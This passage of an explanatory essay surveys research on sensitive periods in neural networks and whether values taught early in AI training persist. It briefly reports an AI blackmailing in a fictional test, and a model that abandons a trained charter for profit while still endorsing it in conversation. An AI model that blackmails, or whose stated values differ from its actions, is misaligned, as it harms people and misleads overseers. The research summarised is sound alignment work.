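This should work well for learning what people are like, but not for getting to know anyone. After those 20 hours, the merged AI would have had a hundred brief acquaintances, much like a toddler in an institution where the staff keep changing. If an AI with human drives needs somebody who keeps coming back, copies can't speed up that part of its upbringing.

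### Do artificial networks have sensitive periods?

If an AI had a sensitive period, developers would have to provide the right company at the right time. Some artificial networks do have one. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated a cataract by blurring an image-recognition network's pictures at the start of training, then trained it for 160 more passes through the clear pictures. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully caught up, and in the worst case it made about three times as many errors. A temporary blur later in training did little or no harm. The network had no brain chemistry, so learning alone can evidently produce a sensitive period.

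Not every deficit had this effect. The network recovered quickly from a period of upside-down pictures or shuffled labels. Pure noise did less harm than blur, apparently because the network learned nothing about pictures from noise but learned to ignore fine detail from blur. Recognising pictures is very different from caring about people, but if social learning worked the same way, misleading company early on could do an AI more lasting harm than no company.

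Language models show almost the opposite pattern to humans. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained small models on German or Finnish and then on English (*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, 2024). These models learned English at least as well as models trained on both languages from the start, but they forgot nearly all of their first language once training on it stopped. Adults who emigrate usually keep their first language, although Korean children adopted in France lost theirs.

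Penalising changes to the connections that mattered most for the first language produced a more human pattern. The models then kept more of that language but learned English less well. Learning therefore does not inevitably produce a sensitive period, and engineers may be able to choose whether an AI has one.

### Do early values outlast later training?

Developers first train a language model on text (pretraining), then use examples and rewards to shape how it behaves as an assistant (post-training). Several recent studies have tested whether values from pretraining persist through post-training.

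In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, making up about 1% of the training text. The share of bad choices on multiple-choice dilemmas fell from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the extra documents still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for an ordinary model. Early exposure was not essential, since in another comparison models trained on such documents only in the last 1% of pretraining chose badly 15% of the time, compared with 13% for models trained on them throughout.

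Developers at two AI companies got different results with larger models. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on the same kind of documents after pretraining, then trained it to reason (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, March 2026). The documents still affected its answers to similar multiple-choice questions but made no consistent difference in realistic conversations and tasks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) used stories about admirable AIs and documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow. These cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, and the improvements in behaviour persisted through later reinforcement learning.

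The documents may explain the difference, since Anthropic's documents described a whole character and the reasons behind it. OpenAI also deliberately left safety examples out of the later training, so that training didn't reinforce what the model had learned from the documents.

A small amount of later training can undo early values if it conflicts with them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents to teach a model about a fictional charter for assigning ships' crews fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. If 164 of the training decisions instead favoured profit over the charter, this fell to 13%, though the model endorsed the charter in conversation as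 before.

Even unrelated training can erase a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that a model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction that had nothing to do with animals. (The comparison was uneven to begin with, because the first model had seen about 27 times as much text about compassion.)

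Some values appear to set early. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions on topics such as immigration and found that they formed early in post-training, when the models learned from example answers. Later training on people's preferences rarely changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed nearly the same opinions. When the researchers used answers that differed sharply, the models' opinions did change.

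Starting as early as possible isn't always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared introducing safety material at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through and 60% of the way through. Models first trained on it at 20% or 60% were often the best at resisting harmful requests, although they had seen less of it. An immediate start worked best when combined with a method that steered the model away from text it associated with harm.

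### When to stop the learning

These studies are weak evidence about an AI with humanlike drives. A language model has no inborn reward for making people happy, so once later training has overwritten its kindness, nothing inside the model would bring it back. An AI with a sympathy drive would keep finding kindness rewarding, and might recover after bad company as some neglected children did. The same drives could also wear away good habits its programmers had taught it, if it didn't find those habits rewarding.

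Programmers, unlike parents, could save copies of the AI as it grew up and return to an earlier one if something went wrong, so they could repeat a missed sensitive period, though this would take extra time. They could also stop a drive from learning new targets once it had attached to the right ones, much as Byrnes imagines a gosling's brain doing a few hours after imprinting begins.

One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that an AI's concepts will keep changing as it learns, so a connection that programmers fixed early might no longer lead to its concept of a person. Byrnes replied that the connection could keep updating whenever the AI was, say, 95% sure it had found the right target. This might keep the drive pointed at people, or the drive might end up responding to meaningless patterns. He doesn't know which would happen, so people might have to keep checking what the drive responds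 to as long as the AI keeps learning.
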